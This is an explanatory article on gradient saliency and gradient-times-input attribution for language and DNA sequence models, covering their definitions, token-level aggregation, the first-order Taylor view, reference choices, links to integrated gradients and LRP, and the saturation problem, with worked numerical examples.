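# Gradient saliency and gradient-times-input attribution for sequence models, and the saturation problem

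## What do gradient saliency and gradient-times-input compute?

Gradient saliency and gradient-times-input are feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a neural network. If a classifier labels a film review as negative, for example, they give each word a number, and the words with the largest numbers are supposed to be the ones that most influenced the label. Both methods compute these numbers from the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Standard machine-learning software calculates this derivative in one backward pass through the network, so the methods are practical even for very large models. But a derivative describes a function only at the point where it is taken. If the function is flat at the given input, a condition called saturation, even a decisive part of the input can score close to zero.

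### From symbols to a matrix of numbers

Sequence models are networks that read an ordered string of symbols, such as text or DNA. The derivative with respect to a symbol is undefined, so the string must first be converted to numbers.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token to an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers learned in training, and stacks these vectors so that a prompt of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns. Models of DNA often use one-hot encoding instead of learned vectors. Each position gets a row of four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three, so a stretch of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers. An *input cell* is one number in either kind of matrix, at one position and one feature.

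The lookup step has no derivative because tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between one token and another. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a difficulty that models with ordinary numerical inputs do not have. The Captum library takes the derivative with respect to the embeddings, then combines the values across each token's embedding into one score.

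### The target score and the backward pass

A network usually has many outputs, but attribution explains one number at a time, called the *target score* and written $S$ below. For a classifier, $S$ is usually a logit, the raw score of one class before the softmax function converts all the class scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, give much the same reason for making logits the default in their attribution library.

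Language models offer more choices of what to explain, since they produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every step. One can explain the logit of the next token, or the log-probability of a whole phrase, which Miglani and colleagues compute by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for models that generate text, also lets users explain a contrast, asking which inputs made the model produce one word and not another. Using a contrast as the target can change the scores. If a word in the prompt raises the logits of "he" and "she" by the same amount, it may score high when the target is "she" but will score zero when the target is the difference between the two logits.

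Once the target $S$ is fixed, a forward pass runs the model on the input and keeps the intermediate values. Backpropagation then works from $S$ back towards the input, one layer at a time. At each layer it multiplies the running result by the layer's own derivative, and it adds up the results where a value fed into several later computations. Training uses the same chain rule calculation to find derivatives with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the input matrix, which gives the derivative of $S$ with respect to every cell at once. A longer prompt makes both passes slower but does not require more of them. Explaining generated text does require more passes, because each output token is a separate target. The full result is then a grid with one score for each pair of input and output tokens.

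### The two definitions

Let $x_{t,i}$ be the cell at position $t$ and feature $i$, and let $g_{t,i}$ be the derivative that the backward pass finds for it:

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,i}}$$

*Gradient saliency* scores the cell by $g_{t,i}$, or by its absolute value. *Gradient-times-input* scores the cell by the product $x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i}$.

People want one score per token, so they have to reduce the *d* cells in a row to a single number. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the two most common ways of doing it. For gradient saliency they take the L2 norm, the length of the gradient vector:

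$$\text{saliency}_t = \sqrt{\sum_i g_{t,i}^2}$$

For gradient-times-input they add up the products, which amounts to a dot product between the gradient and the embedding:

$$\text{gradient-times-input}_t = \sum_i x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i}$$

The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that pushed the score up from one that pushed it down. The dot product keeps the sign. A third option is to sum a token's raw derivatives, keeping their signs. For embeddings, this sum is hard to interpret because it measures how the score would change if every dimension of the embedding rose by the same tiny amount, and there is no reason to expect that direction to be meaningful.

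The choice of reduction can matter as much as the choice of method. For example, suppose a linear model reads the three tokens "this truly shines", with two-dimensional embeddings, separate weights for each position and no constant term. Because the model is linear, its gradient equals its weights.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Signed sum of gradient | L2 norm of gradient | Gradient-times-input |
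|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | (0.4, 0.3) | (3, −4) | −1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| truly | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| shines | (6, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 6 |

"This" ranks first by gradient norm, "truly" by signed sum, and "shines" by gradient-times-input. The last column adds up to 8, the model's output. Although "this" has the largest gradient norm, replacing its embedding with zeros does not change the output, because its two cells contribute 1.2 and −1.2, which cancel.

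Sarti and colleagues call this aggregation step fundamental but often overlooked. In a study of gender bias in machine translation, they took the L2 norm for every method, including gradient-times-input. In the example, the L2 norm gives scores of 1.7 for "this", 1.4 for "truly" and 6.0 for "shines", so a token that contributed nothing now outranks one that contributed a quarter of the output. The label "input × gradient" therefore doesn't fully specify what a paper computed, because the scores also depend on the aggregation.

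One-hot encoded DNA shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the letter at some position is A, and the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 0.1, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by its input, which is 1 for A and 0 for the other letters, so it returns 0.1. Gradient saliency takes the L2 norm of all four derivatives, which is 0.88, mostly because of the large derivative for G, even though G is not the letter at that position.

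Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, pointed out that looking up a word's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector. The derivative with respect to the 1 in that vector is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. Gradient-times-input therefore gives a token the same score whether the embeddings or the one-hot vectors are treated as the input.

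### Sensitivity and contribution

The two methods disagree because they answer different questions, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a good example of this. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives of the final amount with respect to the two investments are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first yields $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second yields $10,000. Most of the money came from the first investment, even though its derivative is smaller.

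The gradient measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Gradient-times-input is meant to estimate *contribution*, which is how much this particular input did to produce this particular output. A model can be highly sensitive at some position in a sentence even though the word there contributed little. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of method local and global, respectively. Bastings and Filippova, who brought the distinction to text, use the words sensitivity and saliency, which is confusing because gradient saliency does not measure saliency by their definition.

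For text, people usually want to measure contribution rather than sensitivity. Sensitivity is a natural measure for images because pixels can be changed slightly, as people do when they build adversarial examples (images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier fails). Words don't allow such small changes. Sensitivity is more useful for DNA than for text, because a large derivative on an absent letter suggests, but does not prove, that a mutation to that letter would change the output.

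A contribution is always measured against a *reference input*, which represents absence and which many authors call a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices, including all zeros, the average input and a sample from the training data. Gradient-times-input always uses all zeros, even though an all-zero embedding normally corresponds to no word.

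*Occlusion* measures a token's contribution directly by replacing the token with its reference value, running the model again, and recording how far the target score falls. It needs one forward pass for the original input and one more for each token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,001 forward passes, while gradient-times-input takes one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova caution that a sentence with a token replaced may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

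In the three-token example, occlusion with zeros gives 0, 2 and 6, the same scores as gradient-times-input. The two methods agree for every linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that several other attribution methods also give the same scores on linear models, so any disagreement among them comes from the network's nonlinearity. For a nonlinear network, gradient-times-input is only a first-order approximation to occlusion.

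### Where the methods came from

Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers in 2013, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010 for Bayesian classifiers. For each pixel, they took the absolute derivative in each of the three colour channels and kept the largest. The maps contained information about where objects were, and the group used them to draw boxes around objects in the ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network was trained only on image labels, and its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry. A month before the saliency paper, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had applied occlusion to the same kind of network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of an image and watching the classifier's output.

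Within a year, Denil and colleagues applied the method to text, to extract the most important sentences from film reviews. They ran their network on a review, treated the opposite of its prediction as the true label, and took the derivative of the resulting loss. Then they ranked sentences by the absolute value of the dot product described above. To check the result, they trained a separate, simple classifier on full reviews and tested it on the extracts. It scored 83.04% on full reviews, 82.84% on the top fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% on a random fifth. This shows that the selected sentences carried the sentiment. It is weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, since a different model classified the extracts.

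Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied plain gradients to sentiment classifiers and plotted the absolute derivative of every embedding dimension. On "I hate the movie", saliency was concentrated on "hate" in all three of their recurrent networks. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network showed high saliency only in the second clause and almost none on "I hate the movie", yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. The network confidently classified the second clause as positive when given it alone, so the first clause had evidently determined the original classification, but the gradient did not show this. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear cases.

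A year later, two of the same researchers turned to occlusion. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) objected that the earlier method made too strong an assumption by treating the score as a linear combination of the inputs. They instead erased words and single embedding dimensions and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", got negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them.

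Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) named the signed product in *Not Just A Black Box*, where they found that multiplying the gradient by the input gave much better saliency maps for images. They used gradient-times-input as a baseline for their proposed replacement, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Later papers credit different groups for the product. Ancona and colleagues cite Shrikumar's group, while Bastings and Filippova cite Denil's, as does *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). Either credit is defensible, because Denil and colleagues used the dot product first but discarded its sign, while Shrikumar and colleagues kept the sign and tied the product to an explicit approximation.

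### Who uses them now

Anyone can run these methods on an open-weight language model in a few lines of code. Captum, the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, provides general attribution methods for PyTorch models, and Inseq builds on it. Interpreto, from December 2025, offers six gradient-based methods and four that perturb the input. By default, it reports scores for whole words rather than tokens and multiplies by the input in gradient-based methods, so its "Saliency" option computes what most papers call gradient-times-input. Different toolkits can therefore give different "saliency" rankings for the same model and sentence, even when used correctly.

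Recent work often uses these methods to inspect single predictions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface that runs saliency, occlusion or a third method through Inseq, draws a heatmap, and uses a second model to describe the heatmap for non-specialists. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that sort patients into risk classes. It uses the log-odds of HIGH against LOW as the target score and computes a gradient–activation score for each token at every layer, which extends the idea of gradient-times-input from the input matrix to the network's internal layers. It describes the resulting maps as illustrations and bases no statistical claim on them, which seems right.

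Others use the scores as input to a further analysis. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed gradient-times-input for 239 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They chose it partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. They used each model's pattern of scores as a fingerprint and could tell whether two models had a documented relationship with 87% accuracy, against 82% for the best alternative method they tested. A fingerprint only has to be stable and distinctive, so this result would hold even if many of the individual word scores were wrong, and it is little evidence that those scores are correct.

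*GrAInS* (2025) uses gradient attribution to find the influential tokens in a prompt and then steers the model's behaviour based on them, so a wrong score leads to a wrong intervention. The paper tested several attribution methods and found integrated gradients the most reliable. This method averages the gradient along a path from the reference input to the actual one, instead of taking it at a single point.

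Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes recommend saliency for quick exploration and integrated gradients for reliable results. The notes are inconsistent about gradient-times-input. One passage warns that saturation still affects it, but a later one lists it among the remedies for saturation. The warning is correct, because multiplying a derivative close to zero by an input of ordinary size still gives a result close to zero.

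## Why multiply the gradient by the input?

Shrikumar's group first valued gradient-times-input because it produced sharper saliency maps, but sharpness is a weak reason to trust a map. In an image with a black background, most pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network does, and the map shows the outline of the picture. Ancona and colleagues remarked that it was unclear how much of the sharpness came from the original image.

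Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, saw this with handwritten digits. They added random noise to the images and compared the maps for a small network. Without noise, multiplying by the input gave very crisp maps, partly because the background cells were zero. As the noise grew, those maps got worse, while maps of the plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

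A better reason comes from calculus. The product estimates how much the target score would change if the input became zero.

### The first-order approximation

Taylor's theorem predicts a function's value at one point from its value and derivatives at another. Here we expand the target score $S$ around the actual input $x$ and use the expansion to predict the output at the all-zero input:

$$S(0) = S(x) - \sum_{t,i} x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} H(\xi)\, x$$

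As before, $g$ is the gradient at $x$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature, and $\xi$ is some point on the straight line between $x$ and zero. Rearranging gives

$$S(x) - S(0) = \sum_{t,i} x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} H(\xi)\, x$$

The left side is the change we want to explain. The right side has the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores, plus a remainder, the curvature term, which the method drops.

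Similarly, if we set only row $t$ of the input matrix to zero, the change in $S$ is the score of token $t$ minus a remainder. Gradient-times-input is therefore a first-order estimate of occlusion with a zero reference. The remainder for one token involves only the curvature among that token's own cells, but the remainder for the total also includes interactions between tokens, so every token's score can be accurate while the total is wrong, or the other way round.

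For the function $S(x) = 10x - x^2$ at $x = 4$, the output is 24 and the slope is 2, so gradient-times-input gives 8. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the dropped remainder is 16, which accounts for the rest of the output. At $x = 5$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero even though the output is 25.

The expansion starts at $x$, so it uses the gradient at $x$. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient-times-input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin, but that expansion would use the gradient at the origin, which in the example would give 10 × 4 = 40 instead of 8.

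The formula with second derivatives assumes a smooth function. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear: it consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist, so the formula would wrongly suggest that there is no error. A version that works for both kinds of network uses the gradient along the whole line from zero to $x$:

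$$S(x) - S(0) = \sum_{t,i} x_{t,i} \int_0^1 g_{t,i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g(\alpha x)$ is the gradient at the scaled-down input $\alpha x$. The true change is therefore the input times the *average* slope between zero and $x$, but gradient-times-input uses the slope at $x$ instead. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 4 is 6, which gives the correct 24, while the slope at 4 is 2. Integrated gradients estimates the average slope, which takes many backward passes.

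### References other than zero

The derivation works equally well for any reference input $x'$:

$$S(x) - S(x') \approx \sum_{t,i} (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, g_{t,i}$$

Gradient-times-input is the special case $x' = 0$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that anyone who uses it has chosen an all-zero reference, intentionally or not. Attribution patching applies the general formula inside the network, with $x'$ taken from the model's activations on another prompt.

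Changing the reference can reverse the sign of a score. The DNA position discussed earlier has the letter A and derivatives of 0.1, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 for A, C, G and T. With a zero reference, A scores 0.1. With a reference of 0.25 in each of the four cells, which represents an unknown letter, A scores 0.1 minus the average of the four derivatives, or −0.1. Each score is correct for its reference, since A raises the output compared with four zeros but lowers it compared with an average letter. For their DNA models, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used the expected frequencies of the four letters as the reference, or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

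Zero can be an arbitrary reference for one-hot inputs too. Suppose we add 5 to a linear DNA model's weights for all four letters at one position and subtract 5 from its constant term. Every real sequence has exactly one letter there, so every prediction stays the same, but the gradient-times-input score at that position rises by 5. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommended in 2016 that users first subtract the average weight at each position from the weights there. Using a reference whose four values at that position add up to 1 also solves the problem, because the added constant then cancels.

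For text it's less clear what a zero reference would mean, since no word has an all-zero embedding. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the best-known defence of using one. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents unimportance in the limit, but concedes that this vector is not a valid input.

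Later papers question whether a zero embedding represents an absence of information. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a black image plainly contains no information, but a zero embedding could lie very close to the embedding of a meaningful word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found that integrated gradients with a zero reference showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and guessed that the reference was the cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the objection to autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. These models never receive a zero embedding in training, so they never learn to treat one as an absence of information.

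A zero reference also favours words with long embeddings. A token's score can't exceed the length of its embedding times the length of its gradient, so a token with a short embedding needs a large gradient to score highly. This is reasonable if the network itself gives words with short embeddings less weight, but it may not, especially if a normalisation layer rescales every embedding to a similar length.

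*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the token for unknown words and the mask token as alternative references. The mask token is the most natural choice for models like BERT, which learn by filling in masked words, but most chatbots are built on autoregressive models, which have no mask token. For these models, using a real word as the reference makes the score easiest to interpret. With "terrible" as the reference for "wonderful", the score estimates the effect of swapping one word for the other, and the model could receive either sentence.

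### When the scores are exact

A linear model leaves no remainder, which is why gradient-times-input matched occlusion in the three-token example. In such a model, the scores of any group of tokens also add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues proved that this holds for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They found near-linear behaviour in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context and all the attribution methods they tested agreed.

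*Completeness* is a weaker requirement: the scores must add up to $S(x) - S(0)$, but individual scores can be wrong. Gradient-times-input satisfies it for many nonlinear networks, as Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions shows.

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its whole input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$:

$$S(\alpha x) = \alpha^k S(x)$$

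Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\sum_{t,i} x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i}(\alpha x) = k\,\alpha^{k-1} S(x)$$

and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_{t,i} x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i} = k\, S(x)$$

The gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to $k$ times the output. A ReLU network has $k = 1$ if it has no biases, which are the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer, and the ReLUs and later layers preserve this doubling. The network's output at zero is zero, so the scores satisfy completeness. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient-times-input is complete only for linear functions is therefore too strict.

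*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proved that, for a homogeneous function of degree $k$, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives each cell exactly $1/k$ of its gradient-times-input score. This is because the gradient at the scaled input $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and the average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$. When $k = 1$, the two methods agree on every cell, so one backward pass replaces the hundred or more that integrated gradients would otherwise need.

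They checked this on three image classifiers, which they trained with and without bias terms. The table shows the average relative difference between gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, and the share of images for which the correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases |
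|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Removing the biases made gradient-times-input and integrated gradients agree almost perfectly, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The small differences that remain come from computing the integral numerically. But ordinary networks have biases, and with biases the two methods differed greatly, so gradient-times-input can be a very poor substitute for integrated gradients in these networks.

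Completeness doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. A ReLU network without biases can compute the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 4$, the output is 5 and the scores are 5 and 0, which add up to the output. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output only from 5 to 4, so the score for $x_1$ is five times its occlusion score.

Language models often have no biases in their linear layers, but other parts of them still prevent the gradient times the input from equalling the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, multiplied the full matrix of derivatives by the input embeddings for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the product did not match the model's actual output vector. He then froze the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factor in each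 activation function at their current values, and repeated the calculation. This time the product matched the output with a relative error of about one in a million.

The scores in Golden's second calculation add up, but they no longer estimate what would happen if a word changed, because a different word would also change the attention weights and everything else he held constant. Golden notes that the match holds only at the exact input.

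Euler's theorem suggests why normalisation is a problem for gradient-times-input. Dividing a vector by its length gives the same result however long the vector is, so the degree is 0 and the scores should add up to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived nearly the same result for the normalisation layers of transformers, where the total is close to zero.

### Biases and thresholds

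Biases often act as thresholds, so that a unit responds only when its input is strong enough. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use a single ReLU with a bias of −10 to show how such a threshold affects the scores. The unit outputs $x - 10$ when $x$ is above 10 and zero otherwise.

| $x$ | Output | Gradient | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
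| 100 | 90 | 1 | 100 |

When $x$ passes 10, the output barely changes, but the score jumps from 0 to just over 10. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore have very different heatmaps. Above the threshold, the score is always too high by 10. At $x = 10.1$ this makes the score about a hundred times the output, but the error matters less as the output grows.

The cause is easy to see on a graph. Gradient-times-input extends the straight piece on which $x$ lies all the way back to zero, and then measures the fall along it. Here the extended line reaches −10, while the real function stops falling at 0. In general, if that line reaches the value $c$ at the zero input, then for any piecewise linear network

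$$\sum_{t,i} x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i} = S(x) - c$$

The total should have been $S(x) - S(0)$, so it is too high by $S(0) - c$. A bias alone doesn't cause this error, because in a linear model the extended line equals $S(0)$ at the zero input. The error arises when the network switches to a different linear piece between $x$ and zero, as this ReLU does at 10.

We can also think of $c$ as the biases' share of the credit. If we treat each bias as an extra input, its score is its value times the derivative of $S$ with respect to it. At $x = 10.1$ the bias scores −10, and 10.1 − 10 gives the correct output of 0.1. But a heatmap shows only the tokens' scores, so it includes the 10.1 and omits the −10. DeepLIFT avoids the jump because it attributes the difference between the actual output and the reference output, which gives the input a score of 0.1.

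### Products and double counting

Transformers multiply activations together in several places. In attention, the model computes a *query* vector for one position and a *key* vector for another, and their product determines how much information flows between the two positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, reduce this to single numbers. Let the query be $Q = 4X$ and the key $K = 5X$, both computed from the same activation $X = 3$. Then

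$$Q = 12, \quad K = 15, \quad QK = 180$$

Setting $X$ to zero would lower the product by 180. By the product rule, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial (QK)}{\partial X} = 4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$$

so gradient-times-input gives $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change. The rule adds the effect of $X$ through the query, with the key held at its full value, to the effect through the key, with the query held at its full value. Each of these alone accounts for the whole 180. Euler's theorem gives the same answer at once, since $QK = 20X^2$ has degree 2.

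Now suppose that the query and key come from two different tokens, each with the value 3. Gradient-times-input gives each token 180, so the total is again 360. That total is still wrong, at twice the product, but each score now correctly estimates the effect of occlusion, because setting either token to zero would remove the entire product.

Edin and colleagues correct the double counting by dividing the gradient by the number of factors, here two. This matches the $1/k$ in Hesse and colleagues' result. In the first case, $X$ gets the correct 180. In the second, each token gets 90, so the total is right, but each score is half of what occlusion would measure. When two tokens matter only in combination, no pair of scores can match occlusion for each token and also sum to the correct total. Dividing is therefore suitable for measuring how much of an output is due to each token, but not for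 predicting the effect of removing one.

Dividing every gradient-times-input score by the same number can't correct the scores for a whole network, because different parts of the network have different degrees. If an output is the sum of a linear term and a product of two activations, gradient-times-input counts the linear term once and the product twice. This ranks tokens that act through products too highly, and the correction has to happen at each multiplication during the backward pass.

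### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks like a different approach because it doesn't explicitly use gradients. It treats the output as a quantity called relevance and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum.

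Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j}\, R_j$$

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient-times-input in a ReLU network. Kindermans and colleagues published their own proof the same year. The argument has four steps.

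1. The denominator is the weighted sum that enters unit $j$, including its bias. If the ReLU is active, this sum equals the unit's activation $a_j$.
2. The relevance of the output unit $k$ is set to its own activation, $R_k = a_k$. When it passes this back, $a_k$ cancels against the denominator, so a unit $j$ one layer below receives $R_j = a_j w_{jk}$.
3. Unit $j$ now passes its relevance back in turn. The factor $a_j$ cancels in the same way, which leaves $R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}$, with the sum taken over active units.
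4. That sum of products of weights is what the chain rule gives for the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to $a_i$. So $R_i$ is the activation times the gradient, and repeating the step carries this result down to the input.

Inactive ReLUs cause no difficulty because they have an activation of zero and receive no relevance, and backpropagation sends no gradient through them either. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest of several values, and both methods send everything back to that value.

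A small network makes the cancellation concrete. The inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and there are two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1) = 5, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 4x_2) = 0$$

The output is $2h_1 + 3h_2 = 10$. LRP assigns all 10 units of relevance to $h_1$. The weighted sum of 5 at $h_1$ consists of 2 from $x_1$, 2 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias, so these receive 4, 4 and 2 units of relevance. The derivatives of the output with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 4, so gradient-times-input also gives the two inputs 4 and 4.

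The proof depends on four conditions:

- **The activation function.** Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations, but this is slightly too broad. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP is the input times a modified gradient, with each activation's slope $f'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. The two are equal for ReLUs and for leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero. They differ for a function that rises and then stays flat at a ceiling, even if it is piecewise linear. For the smooth function tanh at $z = 3$, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.33.
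- **The biases.** They must be in the denominator. If we left the bias out of the small network above, each input would receive 5 instead of 4. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence to networks without biases, but both 2016 proofs allow them.
- **The stabiliser.** In practice, LRP adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. The match becomes exact as this number shrinks to nothing.
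- **The starting point.** The relevance of the output must equal its activation before any final sigmoid or softmax.

Where these conditions hold, LRP and gradient-times-input are the same calculation, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Basic LRP therefore has the same jump at a threshold and gives no credit to an input that acts only by switching a ReLU off. This equivalence doesn't extend to later versions of LRP with different rules. For transformers, for example, Ali and colleagues changed the rules for attention and normalisation specifically to get different scores from gradient-times-input.

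### How far the approximation can be trusted

Taylor's theorem guarantees accuracy only for small changes, and replacing a word's embedding with zeros is not a small change. The estimate's accuracy depends on how close to linear the function is between the input and the reference, which the gradient at the input doesn't measure. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-times-input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did in a small digit classifier with tanh units. They inferred that the slope for each pixel hardly changed as the pixel went to zero. This may not hold for words, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a single pixel is a small part of an image.

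One more forward pass, on the reference input, is enough to compare $S(x) - S(x')$ with the sum of the scores. A large gap means the scores don't account for the total change, though they may still be good estimates of the effect of removing one token at a time, as in the product of two tokens. A small gap is weaker evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because their errors can cancel, and a ReLU network without biases has no gap on any input when the reference is zero.

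Individual scores need a different check. The ReLU at 10.1 has a high score but almost no effect, while $10x - x^2$ at $x = 5$ has a score of zero even though the input accounts for the entire output. Finding such cases requires evaluating the model at inputs other than $x$, for instance by occluding the highest-scoring tokens and a sample of those with scores near zero.

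## How can a decisive input have a gradient near zero?

The function $10x - x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 5$ because it reaches its maximum there. In networks, a slope near zero more often means that a function has risen and then levelled off. A student who needs 50 marks to pass an exam and scores 90 would also have passed with 89 or 91, but would have failed with no marks.

### What counts as saturation

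*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) calls a prediction function saturated when it flattens around the input and so has a tiny gradient there. Flatness alone does not make an input decisive, because a function is also flat in the direction of an input that the network ignores. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) also requires that the output depend crucially on the input whose gradient is near zero.

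Together these give a definition. A model is saturated with respect to a group of input cells $G$ if two things are true:

1. The derivatives of the target score $S$ with respect to the cells in $G$ are close to zero at the input $x$ and in a small region around it.
2. Moving the cells in $G$ to their reference values would change $S$ substantially.

The group can be one cell, one token or several tokens. What counts as "close to zero" depends on the units of the input and the output, so it helps to divide the first-order estimate by the true change:

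$$r_G = \frac{\sum_{(t,i) \in G} (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, g_{t,i}}{S(x) - S(x_{G \to x'})}$$

Here $x_{G \to x'}$ is the input with only the cells in $G$ moved to the reference. The ratio is 1 for a linear model and near 0 for a saturated one. Sarpong and Commey give the example $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The slope there is 0.034, but moving $x$ to zero changes the output by 0.993, so the ratio is about 0.03.

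Saturation also depends on the reference. If we measure the same function against $x' = 0.8$ instead of zero, the true change is only 0.012 and the estimate is 0.007, so the ratio rises to 0.58. The slope at $x = 1$ is the same in both cases, but it approximates the change much better over the shorter step.

### One input on a plateau

In the simplest case, a single input has pushed a unit into a range where small changes to the input no longer affect the unit's output. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. (The paper prints a maximum, but its numbers are only correct with a minimum.) At $x = 1$ the doubled value is 2, the output is 1 and the slope is zero. At $x = 0$ the output is 0, so the input accounts for the whole output at $x = 1$, but gradient-times-input assigns it an attribution of zero.

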